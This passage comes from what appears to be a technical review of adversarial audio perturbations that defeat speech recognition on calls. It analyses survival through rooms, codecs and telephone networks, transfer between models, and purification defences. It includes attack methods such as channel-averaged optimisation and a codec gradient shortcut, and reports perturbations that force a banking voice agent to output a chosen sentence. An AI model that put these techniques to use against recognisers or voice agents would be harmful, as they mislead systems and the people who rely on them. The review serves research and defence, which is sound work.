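Oddly, Semantic Gambit becomes weaker as it receives more speech. At zero delay, the error rate it causes drops from 35.6% after one second of speech to 20.6% after four, and its lead over the audio-only version drops from about 20 points to less than one.

Part of this weakening comes from the test design. A recording has to last at least four seconds to fit one second of speech before a three-second attack, and at least seven to fit four seconds. The later attacks therefore fall on longer recordings, where three damaged seconds contain a smaller share of the words. Xie and colleagues also suggest that the recogniser benefits from more clean speech before the attack. Offline PGD weakened too, from 17.0% to 12.2%, which supports both explanations.

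Neither explains why the audio-only version didn't weaken, with its error rate rising from 15.2% to 19.9%. Xie and colleagues tested whether 16 lists of numbers were too few for the generator to condense a longer text into, by doubling the lists to 32. The results got worse at three of the four lengths, but the change also disrupted the decoder, so the test was largely inconclusive. They conclude that text probably adds less when there is already plenty of speech.

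On a real call, a system would have minutes of speech to use. It could compute the perturbation from only the last second, but it could not remove the earlier speech from the recogniser's context. The results after four seconds may therefore be a better guide to a long call than the results after one.

### Two puzzles in the comparison

The universal perturbation beat the reimplemented 2022 network at all twelve combinations of initial speech and delay. With two seconds of initial speech and no delay, the recogniser got 14.5% of the words wrong under the universal perturbation, compared with 2.2% under the 2022 network and 2.0% on clean speech.

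The 2022 network must have failed to learn a solution that was available to it. A universal perturbation uses no information about the speech, so a predictor that ignored its input could have matched it. The network's poor results therefore can't be explained by how little an attacker can do with sound alone, although Xie and colleagues interpret them that way.

There are several possible reasons. Chiquier and colleagues designed the original for DeepSpeech, with half a second of perturbation and a limit on each sample. The new version had a different recogniser, a three-second window and a limit on total energy. It also had only four passes through the training data, while the universal perturbation had ten and a learning rate more than 30 times higher. Better tuning might have helped a great deal.

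This makes the reimplemented network a weak benchmark. Semantic Gambit's best result is nearly three times that network's error rate but only about twice the universal perturbation's. With a one-second delay, its error rate is 18.9%, less than two points above the universal perturbation's 17.2%.

The second puzzle is that Semantic Gambit's guesses about the speaker's next words worked better than the true words at nine of the twelve settings. For this comparison, Xie and colleagues trained another version of the generator that received the words the speaker was about to say, as transcribed by Wav2Vec 2.0 from the clean recording. At zero delay after one second of speech, the true words gave an error rate of 23.5%, 12 points below the result with guesses.

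A forecast cannot contain more information about the coming speech than a transcript of that speech does. Llama also produces the forecast from the partial transcript, which both versions of the generator received. So the advantage must come from how the generator learned to use the text.

True transcripts may encourage the generator to tailor its noise too closely to particular words. Even when the words are right, their exact timing is unknown, so a perturbation made for "Monday" may land on the word before. A forecast that is often wrong would instead favour noise that works against many continuations. Alternatively, extra text may make training easier for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

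Xie and colleagues conclude that the text helps even when it doesn't match what the speaker says. But their audio-only version lacks both the partial transcript and the forecast, so comparing against it does not show that the forecast itself helps. Testing the system with forecasts taken from unrelated sentences would help settle this. If those worked equally well, the system could drop the language model and nearly all of its delay.

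The pattern also reverses at a realistic delay of one second, where the true words did better than the forecasts at three of the four settings, by up to 4.5 points. The results vary too much between training runs for this to be strong evidence, but it means the finding that forecasts beat the true words rests mainly on delays the system can't meet.

The test speech may also have been unusually predictable. The recordings are readings of public-domain books, and a language model may have seen some of these books in training. Conversation contains more false starts, names and changes of subject, so the forecasts would probably be less accurate on a call. If accuracy matters as little as the zero-delay results suggest, the drop would do limited harm.

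### Why 35.6% is not a step down from 80.2%

Neural Voice Camouflage's 80.2% looks far stronger than Semantic Gambit's 35.6%, but the two tests differed too much for a direct comparison.

The recognisers were different, and DeepSpeech made far more mistakes even on clean speech. A more accurate recogniser can generally recover better from noise, but in the 2022 study, stale PGD perturbations did more damage to the newer Wav2Vec 2.0 than to DeepSpeech.

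Chiquier and colleagues also perturbed whole recordings, whereas Semantic Gambit altered only three seconds of each and counted all the words in its error rate. Within those three seconds, the damage can be severe. In Semantic Gambit's best setting, the median error rate was 93.3% for sentences of 6 to 15 words but 27.2% for longer ones. On Common Voice, whose clips average 5.3 seconds, the same generator raised the error rate by a median of 183 percentage points, though Wav2Vec 2.0 already got about 26% of the words wrong there without the attack.

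The size limits also differed. Chiquier and colleagues let each sample change by at most 0.008, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. Semantic Gambit had to meet an SNR of 20 dB but had no cap on individual samples. In a test with two seconds of initial speech, its peaks averaged 0.034, more than four times the older attack's limit.

Coverage matters most for a caller who wants to keep a whole conversation out of a transcript. Neural Voice Camouflage and VSMask generate new perturbation about every half-second for as long as the person talks. Xie and colleagues attacked a single window in each recording, so the recogniser could transcribe the clean speech before and after it.

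## Does a perturbation survive the room, the codec and the telephone network?

Most of the tests described so far fed a clean recording with an added perturbation directly to the target system. On a call, a series of devices and programs alter the audio first. Engineers build them to preserve what people can hear, so they may not preserve a good perturbation, which people hardly hear.

### Through a loudspeaker and a room

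A perturbation played aloud passes through a loudspeaker and a room, both of which an in-path perturbation skips. The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others. The room adds reflections, so the microphone also picks up many weaker, delayed copies of the perturbation. A reflection that travels 34 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives about a millisecond late and partly cancels the perturbation at 500 Hz.

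Protopopov measured how much it helps to simulate playback conditions when optimising a perturbation. Each perturbation was meant to make Wav2Vec 2.0 output a chosen sentence and was played ten times from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. The version optimised with simulated rooms, random time shifts and a filter imitating the loudspeaker and microphone produced the exact sentence four times, with 9% of the words wrong on average. The version without simulated rooms never produced the sentence, and 87% of the words were wrong. There were two successes without the filter and one without the time shifts. Ten playbacks are too few to tell whether the difference between two and four successes is due to chance, but simulating rooms clearly helped.

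*Imperio* (2019) reports that optimising perturbations over varied simulated rooms also worked against Kaldi, another recogniser, even in unfamiliar rooms and with no direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes perturbations that succeeded at least half the time, both when played through a loudspeaker and when broadcast over the radio.

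A newer attack seems to lose almost none of its effectiveness when played in a room. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert speech into features describing its sounds, change those features, and turn them back into speech with a vocoder, a network that generates audio. They played 100 utterances by three people through a loudspeaker indoors and re-recorded them on smartphones. The recogniser got 78.2% of the words wrong, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech replayed the same way. In a separate digital test, ten volunteers who transcribed the altered speech got 5.5% of the words wrong.

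The replay test did not involve a phone call. The loudspeaker played complete altered speech, so no added audio had to mix with a live voice. Liao and colleagues did not replay an ordinary waveform perturbation for comparison, so the test does not show that changing features made the attack robust. Each utterance took 50 optimisation steps and about ten seconds to prepare.

### Processing inside the phone

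A phone or calling application usually cancels echo, suppresses noise and evens out the volume before it compresses the speech. A perturbation from an external module or a virtual microphone has to pass through this processing. Software inside the phone's own audio system could add the perturbation after it.

If the phone making the call also plays the perturbation aloud, echo cancellation may remove much of it from the outgoing audio. The canceller has no copy of sound played by a separate device, so it would treat that sound as part of the room.

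Noise suppression turns down the parts of each frame that seem to contain more noise than speech. In one test, it barely reduced a perturbation's effect. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a suppressor on ordinary background noise and applied it to speech with a perturbation about 31 dB quieter than the voice. For male speakers, the perturbation had raised a speaker recogniser's equal error rate from 1.2% to 56.7%, and the rate was still 56.6% after noise suppression.

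The suppressor probably failed because the perturbation did not resemble the noise it had been trained to remove. Low volume doesn't explain the failure, since the training noise was equally quiet. A louder, looping perturbation, such as the one Mathov and colleagues sent over Skype at 16.7 dB, might be easier to detect. Even the denoiser built as a defence in *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems* (2021) lowered DeepSpeech's error rate under attack by only about 7.7%.

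Automatic gain control multiplies the speech and the perturbation by the same factor, so the SNR stays the same unless the loudest peaks get clipped. Pauses are a bigger problem. To save data, many phones stop sending audio when nobody is speaking, and the receiving phone generates faint background noise instead, so any perturbation in the pause is lost. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), reports that recognisers often discard pauses too. A prefix played before the caller speaks might therefore never reach the part of the recogniser it was meant to mislead.

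### Narrowband and wideband calls

Traditional (narrowband) telephony carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz at 8,000 samples a second. Wideband calls, including most internet calls, carry roughly 50 to 7,000 Hz at 16,000 samples a second or more. Resampling a narrowband call at a higher rate does not restore the missing frequencies.

A perturbation can depend heavily on high frequencies. When Liao and colleagues removed them with a low-pass filter, the error rate that PGD caused on Whisper fell from 61.1% to 16.3%. The error rate from a prefix designed to silence Whisper fell from 99.5% to 7.5%, barely above the 6.5% for clean filtered speech. The error rate from their own feature-based attack fell only from 75.4% to 68.4%.

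The share of a perturbation's energy that a call removes is a poor guide to how much of its effect is lost. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, measured a waveform perturbation with 30% of its energy above 4,000 Hz. Removing that energy would make the perturbation only about 1.5 dB quieter, but it would remove most of the effect if the target system's mistakes depended mainly on those frequencies.

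Roh and colleagues also tested perturbations made by changing the latent code of EnCodec, a neural codec. Only 12% of the perturbations' energy was above 4,000 Hz, because EnCodec's decoder turns changes in the code mostly into lower frequencies. That should help on a narrowband call, but about 42% of the energy was below 400 Hz, and a traditional telephone line removes everything below about 300 Hz. The tests covered several codecs but no narrowband telephone line, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain on one.

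A caller may not know whether a call is wideband or narrowband, and a wideband call can become narrowband when it reaches an older network. A perturbation should therefore preferably work with only the frequencies that both carry.

### What a lossy codec keeps

A codec saves data by storing some parts of the sound less precisely. One common way is to measure the strength of each frequency and round it, using larger steps where people are less likely to notice. Suppose the step is 4. A component with a strength of 9 is rounded to 8. If a perturbation raises it to 9.7, it is still rounded to 8, and the perturbation disappears. If the component starts at 9.7, the same perturbation raises it to 10.4, which is rounded to 12 instead of 8, so a change of 0.7 arrives as a change of 4.

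In *Never Stop Speaking* (August 2026), Cheng, Xiang and colleagues found that MP3 compression weakens an attack on speech language models, which take in and produce speech directly. The attack makes the model keep generating output, mostly silence, until it reaches its length limit. Before compression, it succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on three models. Its perturbations were limited to 0.0001 of full scale, or about 3 units on the 16-bit scale, so rounding could easily destroy them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the much louder perturbations that most live designs use.

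Compression can also make a transcript worse, because it damages the speech. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran PGD on two recognisers and then compressed the audio:

| Processing after PGD | WER, Whisper | WER, Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3, 8 kilobits a second | 19.6% | 17.5% |
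| Opus, 4.5 kilobits a second | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Three neural codecs, about 4.5 kilobits a second | 8.9–11.1% | 5.2–6.3% |

Opus halved Whisper's error rate but raised Wav2Vec 2.0's, which the perturbation had increased only slightly. The bitrates were far below those of most internet calls, and higher bitrates would degrade both the speech and the perturbation less. The neural codecs removed more of the perturbation while preserving the speech better, so perturbations may be less effective if calling services adopt these codecs.

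The effect of compression also depends on how the perturbation was made. Chen and colleagues tested AAC, a codec common in music streaming. For perturbations optimised one recording at a time, AAC cut the equal error rate by nearly two-thirds, from 56.7% to 21.6%. For a version of Yao and colleagues' single-pass generator, it cut the rate by about a third, from 18.6% to 12.6%. The optimised perturbations still caused a higher error rate after compression.

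### Lost packets

Networks sometimes lose packets of audio. The receiving device fills each gap by extending or repeating the sound before it, along with the perturbation in that sound. If the caller only wants a poor transcript, losing one packet in fifty should matter little, and the gap may even cause another transcription error.

Packet loss is a bigger problem for an attacker who needs an exact sentence. With 20-millisecond packets, a one-second command takes 50 packets. If each has an independent 2% chance of being lost, all 50 arrive only 36% of the time. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes an attack on voice authentication that compensates for lost packets with an Opus option that sends redundant data, set for a loss of 2%. According to the paper, the attack's changes should survive compression because they make synthetic speech more like human speech,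 which a codec is designed to preserve.

### The 2019 telephone experiment

*Hear “No Evil”, See “Kenansville”* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack designed for dissidents whose phone calls a government transcribes in bulk. The attack splits the recording into components, deletes the weak ones, and rebuilds the audio from the rest, without adding noise to the speech.

They used two ways of splitting the recording. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) measures how much of the sound is at each frequency. Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) finds recurring patterns in the recording itself, and each pattern can combine several frequencies. For the DFT, the perturbation at frequency f is

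δ(f) = −X(f) if |X(f)| is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where X(f) is the speech at that frequency. A program raises the threshold if the recogniser still gets the word right and lowers it if the recogniser gets it wrong, to preserve as much of the sound as possible. This takes at most 15 queries.

Abdullah and colleagues attacked seven systems in all: two Google recognisers, Facebook's Wit, two versions of DeepSpeech, the older CMU Sphinx, and Microsoft's speaker recogniser. The two versions of the attack made each of five speech recognisers get at least 85% of single words wrong, with less distortion than the codec of second-generation mobile phones causes. Google's recogniser for phone calls was more resistant to the attack than its ordinary one.

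For the telephone test, Abdullah and colleagues took altered recordings that had already misled the recognisers and sent them over the internet and AT&T's 4G network to an iPhone 6. They recorded the audio there and gave it to the recognisers again. The DFT version survived better overall, though not on every recogniser. Wit, for example, was fooled less by the DFT version than by the SSA one. They conclude that the altered audio is likely to survive a mobile network, but for the speaker recogniser this is only an inference.

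The network distorted the speech more than the attack did. In one set of tests that altered single speech sounds, the average squared change was 0.0067 from the attack and 0.0181 from sending audio over 4G. Recognisers can evidently tolerate a lot of distortion and still fail when particular components of the speech are missing.

### Why deletion can outlast added detail

Fine detail added to speech reaches the recogniser only if the codec encodes it. A component deleted before encoding needs no data, and the codec cannot restore it because it never receives it. The missing frequency bands in LiveMask should survive for the same reason. SSA makes finer changes than the DFT, and Abdullah and colleagues think the network's compression blurred those changes.

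But deleting a weak component makes no difference to the audio that arrives if the codec would have discarded it anyway, so the attack has to remove components that the codec would have kept. Google's phone recogniser was more robust, perhaps because it was trained on speech that had already lost its weak components to compression.

### Was it real-time?

Abdullah and colleagues prepared the telephone recordings in advance and did not time their method, although they call the attack near-real-time. They cite a measurement of about 0.5 milliseconds for a DFT of 4,096 samples on an Android phone. At 16,000 samples a second, those samples take 256 milliseconds to collect, so nearly all of the delay would come from waiting for the audio.

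Shorter blocks would reduce it. In other tests, they altered one speech sound at a time, in windows of about 31 milliseconds, by deleting half the components without any search. A live version could apply the same fixed rule but would also have to decide which sounds to alter. Vowels were the most vulnerable, and one altered sound could make Wit get about seven of the next ten words wrong.

People could still follow the altered speech over the phone. Sixty-one people took an automated call and transcribed a one-minute conversation, parts of which had been altered. On average they transcribed 90% of the altered passages correctly and 98% of the unaltered ones. Abdullah and colleagues don't count this difference as significant, but only because they set an unusually strict threshold. A gap that large would occur by chance 2.4% of the time, so the attack may well make speech slightly harder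 to follow.

### Real calls, replays and simulations

Only three of these tests sent altered speech over an actual calling service. The others replayed it in a room or compressed it in software:

| Test | Path of the audio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | Real 4G call, recordings altered in advance | DFT version survived better than SSA |
| Mathov and colleagues | Real Skype call, recordings altered live | Topics still detected: 10% before Skype, 20% after |
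| Jin and colleagues | Real Zoom call | 80% success |
| Liao and colleagues | Replay, loudspeaker to smartphone | 78.2% WER |
| Protopopov | Replay, loudspeaker to laptop | Exact sentence in 4 of 10 playbacks |
| Prescott and colleagues | Compression in software | Whisper's WER halved by Opus |
| Chen and colleagues | Compression in software | Error rate cut from 56.7% to 21.6% by AAC |
| Cheng and colleagues | Compression in software | Attack weakened by MP3 |

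The Skype and Zoom results are the most useful for a caller, because the perturbation went through all of the service's live audio processing. They suggest that an internet call weakens a perturbation without destroying it. There is less evidence for ordinary telephone calls. Mobile codecs such as AMR model speech differently from MP3 or AAC, so results with MP3 or AAC may not apply to mobile calls.

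### Training over simulated channels

A perturbation is more likely to survive a channel if the program takes the channel into account while computing it. The usual method, called expectation over transformation, averages the loss over many possible channels:

maximise the average, over c, of L(c(x + δ), y)

Here c is a randomly chosen channel, such as a particular room, filter or codec bitrate. Echoes and filters are easy to include because they are weighted sums with simple gradients. For over-the-air attacks, the program applies the effects of the loudspeaker and room to δ before adding it to the speech.

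Codecs are harder to include because of the rounding. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value exactly the same, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives the search no direction. Roh and colleagues replace the codec with

C(x) = hold(Opus(x) − x) + x

where "hold" tells the program to treat the bracket as a constant when it calculates the gradient. On the forward pass, the two x terms cancel and leave the real output of Opus. On the backward pass, only the final x has a gradient, so the program acts as though the codec had changed nothing.

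The search takes 1,000 steps per recording. The first 300 leave out the Opus codec, because its noisy gradients would give the search a poor start. After that, every other step runs the audio through Opus at a random bitrate between 16 and 128 kilobits a second. In a test with music, a perturbation trained without Opus worked every time on uncompressed audio but never at 32 kilobits a second or less. Training with Opus raised the success rate at those bitrates to as much as 60%, while the rate on uncompressed audio fell only to 97.5%.

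On recorded banking requests, the attack made a voice agent output a chosen sentence in 82% of cases at 128 kilobits a second, 62% at 32 and 36% at 16. Speech calls often use the lower bitrates. The perturbations were also loud. In a related test with another model, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB, so the perturbation had about a quarter of the speech's energy.

In that related test, an attack on the waveform with the same training and SNR never succeeded more than 26% of the time, while the attack on EnCodec's latent code succeeded 80% to 88% of the time. Roh and colleagues attribute the gap to the high frequencies that Opus discards. But Opus discards much less at 192 kilobits a second than at 64, and the waveform attack did hardly better at the higher rate, so it was probably weak for other reasons too. Training with Opus did not prepare the latent-code attack for every codec,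 since it succeeded up to 90% of the time after MP3 compression but only 2% after AAC.

Pretending that the codec changes nothing works less well for neural codecs, which choose the nearest entry from fixed lists. With this shortcut and their largest size limit, Prescott and colleagues raised Whisper's error rate to 107% through MP3 and 55% through Opus, but only to 16–25% through the neural codecs. They then replaced the choice of the nearest entry with an average of all the entries, weighted towards the nearer ones. This average has a useful gradient and made the attack considerably stronger at many of the codecs' settings.

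### Who pays for the simulation

Per-utterance optimisation must repeat the channel simulation for every recording, and often at every step. Ten steps of PGD on two seconds of speech would take about 0.18 seconds by the earlier estimate. Averaging over five channels one after another would raise that to about 0.9 seconds, before counting the time to run the codecs. Choosing one random channel per step, as Roh and colleagues do, keeps each step short, but ten steps would sample only ten channels.

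For a trained generator, the same average goes into the training loss:

maximise over θ: the average, over n and c, of L(c(xₙ + G(xₙ; θ)), yₙ)

Simulating five channels for every recording might lengthen the training of Semantic Gambit's generator from 15.5 hours to about 78, but it would not slow the generator during a call. A universal perturbation has the same advantage, since Li and colleagues needed room echoes only while training their half-second sounds. The simulation has to cover the channels callers use, but a trained design can add a new codec by retraining once, without adding work during calls.

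## Does a fast perturbation work against an unknown or defended system?

Training over simulated channels prepares a perturbation for its route to the target system, but a live caller seldom knows which system that is and can't test the perturbation on it first. The perturbation also can't change after the call, while anyone who recorded it can keep the recording for years and then run it through newer recognisers and any cleaning method that exists by then.

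### From one recogniser to another

A perturbation can fail on a second model because the gradients are different, which is also why it becomes less effective on later speech. Recognisers that respond to similar patterns in the audio should therefore share more weaknesses.

Xie and colleagues trained Semantic Gambit, which forecasts the caller's next words, against Wav2Vec 2.0. They then gave the perturbed speech to HuBERT, a similar recogniser that also uses CTC. HuBERT got at most 19.05% of the words wrong, compared with 35.6% for Wav2Vec 2.0 in the same setting. On clean speech, each got about 2% wrong. Averaged over all twelve combinations of initial speech and delay, the error rate was 11.3% when the attack was transferred from Wav2Vec 2.0 to HuBERT and 8.4% in the other direction.

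The 19.05% figure assumes no computing delay. With a one-second delay, which the system could meet, HuBERT's error rate averaged 9.1%. A universal perturbation made for Wav2Vec 2.0 needs no computing during the call, and it produced an average error rate of 8.8%. Forecasting the words therefore seems to give a live caller almost no advantage against an unfamiliar recogniser.

Neural Voice Camouflage, the predictive network that Chiquier and colleagues trained against DeepSpeech, was less effective against Wav2Vec 2.0 but still raised its WER from 3.8% to 28.0%, compared with 80.2% on DeepSpeech. However, Wav2Vec 2.0 got only 6.4% of the characters wrong, so many of the wrong words were probably off by a letter or two, and a reader could guess them.

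### Whisper and the commercial services

Semantic Gambit had almost no effect on Whisper-small, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% for clean speech. Xie and colleagues also tried a generator trained against HuBERT, another given the speaker's true next words, and a universal perturbation. None did better. Even within the three perturbed seconds, the median error rate was zero.

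The researchers suggest several reasons for Whisper's resistance. It can correct for a damaged sound by predicting the likely wording. It also processes 30 seconds of audio at once, which includes the clean speech on both sides of the perturbation. Its input is a mel-spectrogram, while Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform, so a perturbation fitted to their first layers may have nothing similar to act on in Whisper. Finally, its developers trained it on 680,000 hours of labelled speech. A continuous perturbation on a call would leave Whisper no clean speech to use as context, so the test may overstate its resistance.

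Xie and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from Whisper's architecture, not from the design of the attack. AudioShield's results count against that general conclusion. Its perturbation changes a compressed version of the speech, and Jin and colleagues trained it only on DeepSpeech2, a CTC recogniser. It still succeeded on 85% of recordings with Whisper-large-v3, where the WER was 97%. It also succeeded 77% and 80% of the time on two recognisers built on large language models, so a strong language model does not make a recogniser immune. Its success rate on the commercial services of Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba stayed high on recordings of eight to ten seconds.

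The loudness of the perturbation probably explains much of the difference. Semantic Gambit was limited to an SNR of 20 dB, whereas AudioShield has no limit on how much it changes the waveform. AudioShield also altered whole recordings, while Semantic Gambit altered only three seconds.

Perturbations can also transfer from Whisper to other models. Liao and colleagues changed speech features to mislead Whisper-small, and the same audio also misled HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, but their method is too slow for a live call. A generator trained against Wav2Vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper together, as Xie and colleagues propose, might be faster.

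An attacker who needs the recogniser to output an exact sentence is less likely to succeed. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that found targeted perturbations are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers.

### Private versions of public models

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser such as Whisper, continuing its training on their own recordings. The resulting model is private but may keep the public model's weaknesses. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations on four public models and tested them on fine-tuned versions in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, without sending any queries to the private versions. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, with an SNR of at least 27 dB. The perturbations still worked on models fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

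A caller may therefore only have to guess which public model an eavesdropper started from. But Nafez and colleagues found this shared weakness by running PGD on complete recordings, and a live method may not be able to exploit it as fully.

### Subtracting a known perturbation

If a device adds a perturbation δ to a caller's speech and an eavesdropper has a copy of δ, the eavesdropper can line the copy up with the recording, match its loudness and subtract it. Chiquier and colleagues cite this as a weakness of universal perturbations. The eavesdropper could get a copy from the same software that callers download.

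An eavesdropper without a copy of the loop could estimate it by averaging its repetitions. A three-second loop plays 100 times in a five-minute call. Averaging those 100 stretches leaves the loop at full strength but reduces unrelated speech to about a hundredth of its energy, a drop of 20 dB. If the loop started 16.7 dB below the speech, as in Mathov and colleagues' Skype test, the average would contain about twice as much energy from the loop as from leftover speech. The estimate would improve with longer calls and with pauses, when the loop plays alone. A codec would make subtracting the estimate less exact, because it alters the loop slightly differently each time.

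Changing the perturbation makes this harder. AudioShield picks from a set of perturbations, and its decoder turns each one into different sounds depending on the speech, so the waveform contains no fixed noise to average out.

Neural Voice Camouflage produces a new perturbation every half-second, but if its network is public, an eavesdropper might still be able to remove each one. The opening seconds of speech are clean because the network has not yet heard enough to respond. The eavesdropper could use that clean speech to compute the first perturbation, subtract it, and use the recovered speech to compute the next. Codec errors might soon make the recovered speech too inaccurate for this to work, and none of these studies tested the attack. Giving each caller a differently trained network would be a simple precaution.

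### Denoising the audio or retraining the recogniser

An operator who doesn't know the perturbation can try a general denoiser. Another option is adversarial training, which adds perturbed speech to the recogniser's training data with the correct transcripts. Chiquier and colleagues tested both on DeepSpeech, along with a language model that steers the transcript towards real words:

| Recogniser | WER, clean speech | WER, Neural Voice Camouflage | WER, offline PGD |
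|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 11.3% | 80.2% | 100.9% |
| With a language model | 9.6% | 87.6% | 100.5% |
| With a denoiser | 12.1% | 47.0% | 28.0% |
| After adversarial training | 18.7% | 52.5% | 82.8% |

The language model made the transcripts worse because it tended to split a non-existent word into two real ones. The denoiser and adversarial training each undid much of the damage, but the transcripts were still poor. Adversarial training also raised the error rate on clean speech by more than seven points, a serious drawback for an operator whose callers mostly use no perturbation.

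The 47.0% figure comes from a camouflage network that Chiquier and colleagues retrained with the denoiser in place, so it applies to a caller who knows the defence. A caller who doesn't would probably do worse. For adversarial training, Chiquier and colleagues write in one passage that they retrained the network and in another that they did not.

After denoising, offline PGD did less damage than the predictive network, even though PGD had the whole recording and 30 steps. Perhaps noise that must work against many possible continuations depends less on the fine details that a denoiser removes.

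Nafez and colleagues found ordinary adversarial training too weak against perturbations from a public base model. Such training is meant to make the recogniser resistant to every small change, which is hard when the model must choose among tens of thousands of pieces of text at each step. They instead fine-tuned the private model on perturbations computed with the public one, and trained it to represent perturbed speech internally much as the public model represents clean speech. The complete method cut the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%.

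An attacker who knows about this defence can train a similar model with the same method and compute perturbations on it. To counter this, Nafez and colleagues also trained on perturbations computed from a mixture of the public and private models' gradients, which helped substantially but somewhat weakened protection against the simpler attack. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes more generally that retraining often protects only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

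Simple processing did little against AudioShield. Jin and colleagues averaged neighbouring samples, which blurs out fine noise, and separately reduced the sampling rate to as little as 10,000 samples a second. AudioShield's success rate on the four commercial services stayed between 75% and 91%. They also passed the protected speech through AudioShield's own autoencoder again to try to remove the change, but the word error rate was about 105% and people could no longer understand the speech.

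These tests did not include a trained denoiser, the stronger purifiers now available, or an attempt to subtract a known change from the compressed code. The failed reconstruction suggests that the encoder would not recover the code accurately enough for subtraction to work.

AudioShield may also be easy to detect. One detector transcribes the first part of a recording and checks whether it matches the start of the full transcript, since a perturbation often makes the two disagree. Given one protected and one ordinary recording, a detector that used the first three-quarters of each would pick out the protected one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Jin and colleagues present this result as resilience because earlier perturbations were slightly easier to detect, but a detector this accurate would still help an eavesdropper choose which calls to examine more closely.

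### Purification with diffusion models

The strongest purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy audio into clean speech in small steps. AudioPure adds enough random noise to the recording to mask much of the perturbation, then removes both. Adding too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, while adding too much destroys details of the voice, which the model replaces with generic speech.

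Those lost details matter to someone cloning a voice. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, therefore added a repair stage. Their method, PhonePuRe, works as follows:

1. A diffusion model adds a little noise to the protected speech and removes it over three steps.
2. A program aligns a transcript with the audio and looks up the average spectrum of each speech sound.
3. A second diffusion model uses those averages as a guide while it restores the lost detail, normally over 30 steps.

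The second model needs no protected speech for training. Fan and colleagues noticed that after the first stage, a cloning model responds to protected and unprotected recordings in much the same way. They could therefore train the repair model on ordinary speech, paired with versions that had been through the first stage, and then use it on protected speech.

They tested three defences against voice cloning on 25 speakers and up to six cloning models. The table gives the share of clones that one speaker recogniser accepted as the real person:

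| Defence | No purification | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16.4% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 77.7% | 86.1% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.9% | 71.2% | 83.0% |

Twenty listeners also found the clones closer to the real voice after PhonePuRe than after the other purifiers. *TTS-Guard* (2026) confirms the main result, reporting that PhonePuRe cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%.

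Simple operations such as filtering and resampling were far less effective in Fan and colleagues' tests, so surviving them is only limited evidence that a defence is robust. *Silence-the-Mimic* still blocked more than 90% of clones after coarser rounding, resampling, filtering, and rebuilding the audio from a mel-spectrogram, but none of these four operations is a diffusion purifier.

All three defences in the table optimise a perturbation for each recording, so the results are only indirect evidence about fast designs. Still, a faster method has no obvious advantage against a purifier. Designers could train a generator with the purifier in place, much as they can train it over simulated codecs, but Fan and colleagues found it difficult to overcome the purifier even with a slow search. When they gave AttackVC full knowledge of PhonePuRe and 150 optimisation steps, the recogniser still accepted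 more than 80% of the clones from one model, compared with 93.5% without that knowledge. They caution that techniques like those that have beaten diffusion purifiers for images might work for speech.

### What removal costs

*SafeSpeech* argues that denoising a protected recording can remove part of the speaker's voice, which an impostor needs, along with the perturbation. It reports that when an impostor trained a cloning model on protected recordings cleaned with the denoiser DEMUCS, the similarity between the clones and the real voice was only 0.284. With spectral gating, it was 0.233.

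Sang and Liu (2025) interpret the same experiment as a failure in *SceneGuard*. They write that denoising reduced the protection by up to 42%, because similarity rose from 0.204 to 0.284. That rise is 39%, not 42%, and the percentage rise in similarity is not the share of protection lost. If clones of unprotected speech scored 0.6, for instance, protection would have lowered similarity by 0.396 before denoising and 0.316 after it, a loss of about a fifth.

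Sang and Liu propose hiding the voice in audible background noise that suits the setting, such as airport noise for a call from an airport, because denoisers find it harder to separate. In their tests, denoising further lowered the similarity between protected and original speech, from 0.937 to 0.745, which they count as stronger protection. But they did not denoise unprotected speech for comparison, so denoising alone may have caused much of the drop. The protection was also weak, cutting the success rate of cloning only from 20% to 13.3%.

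DAP, another diffusion purifier, removes noise directly without adding any first. According to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), DAP produces better-sounding speech than AudioPure but takes longer and needs a large collection of perturbed speech for training.

That effort can be worthwhile. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* protects recordings that someone might use to identify an anonymised speaker. Without purification, its perturbation raised a speaker recogniser's equal error rate from 14% to 45%. Most purifiers weakened the perturbation but added distortions that made identification harder. One purifier, DAP, almost completely removed the protection whenever the perturbation had a size limit.

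A bank faces a different trade-off because it has to both recognise the customer and reject synthetic voices. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* warns that purification can erase the traces that reveal a fake. The bank could keep an untouched copy for its fake-speech detector, though an attacker's perturbation might mislead that detector too.

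### Responding during the call or processing it later

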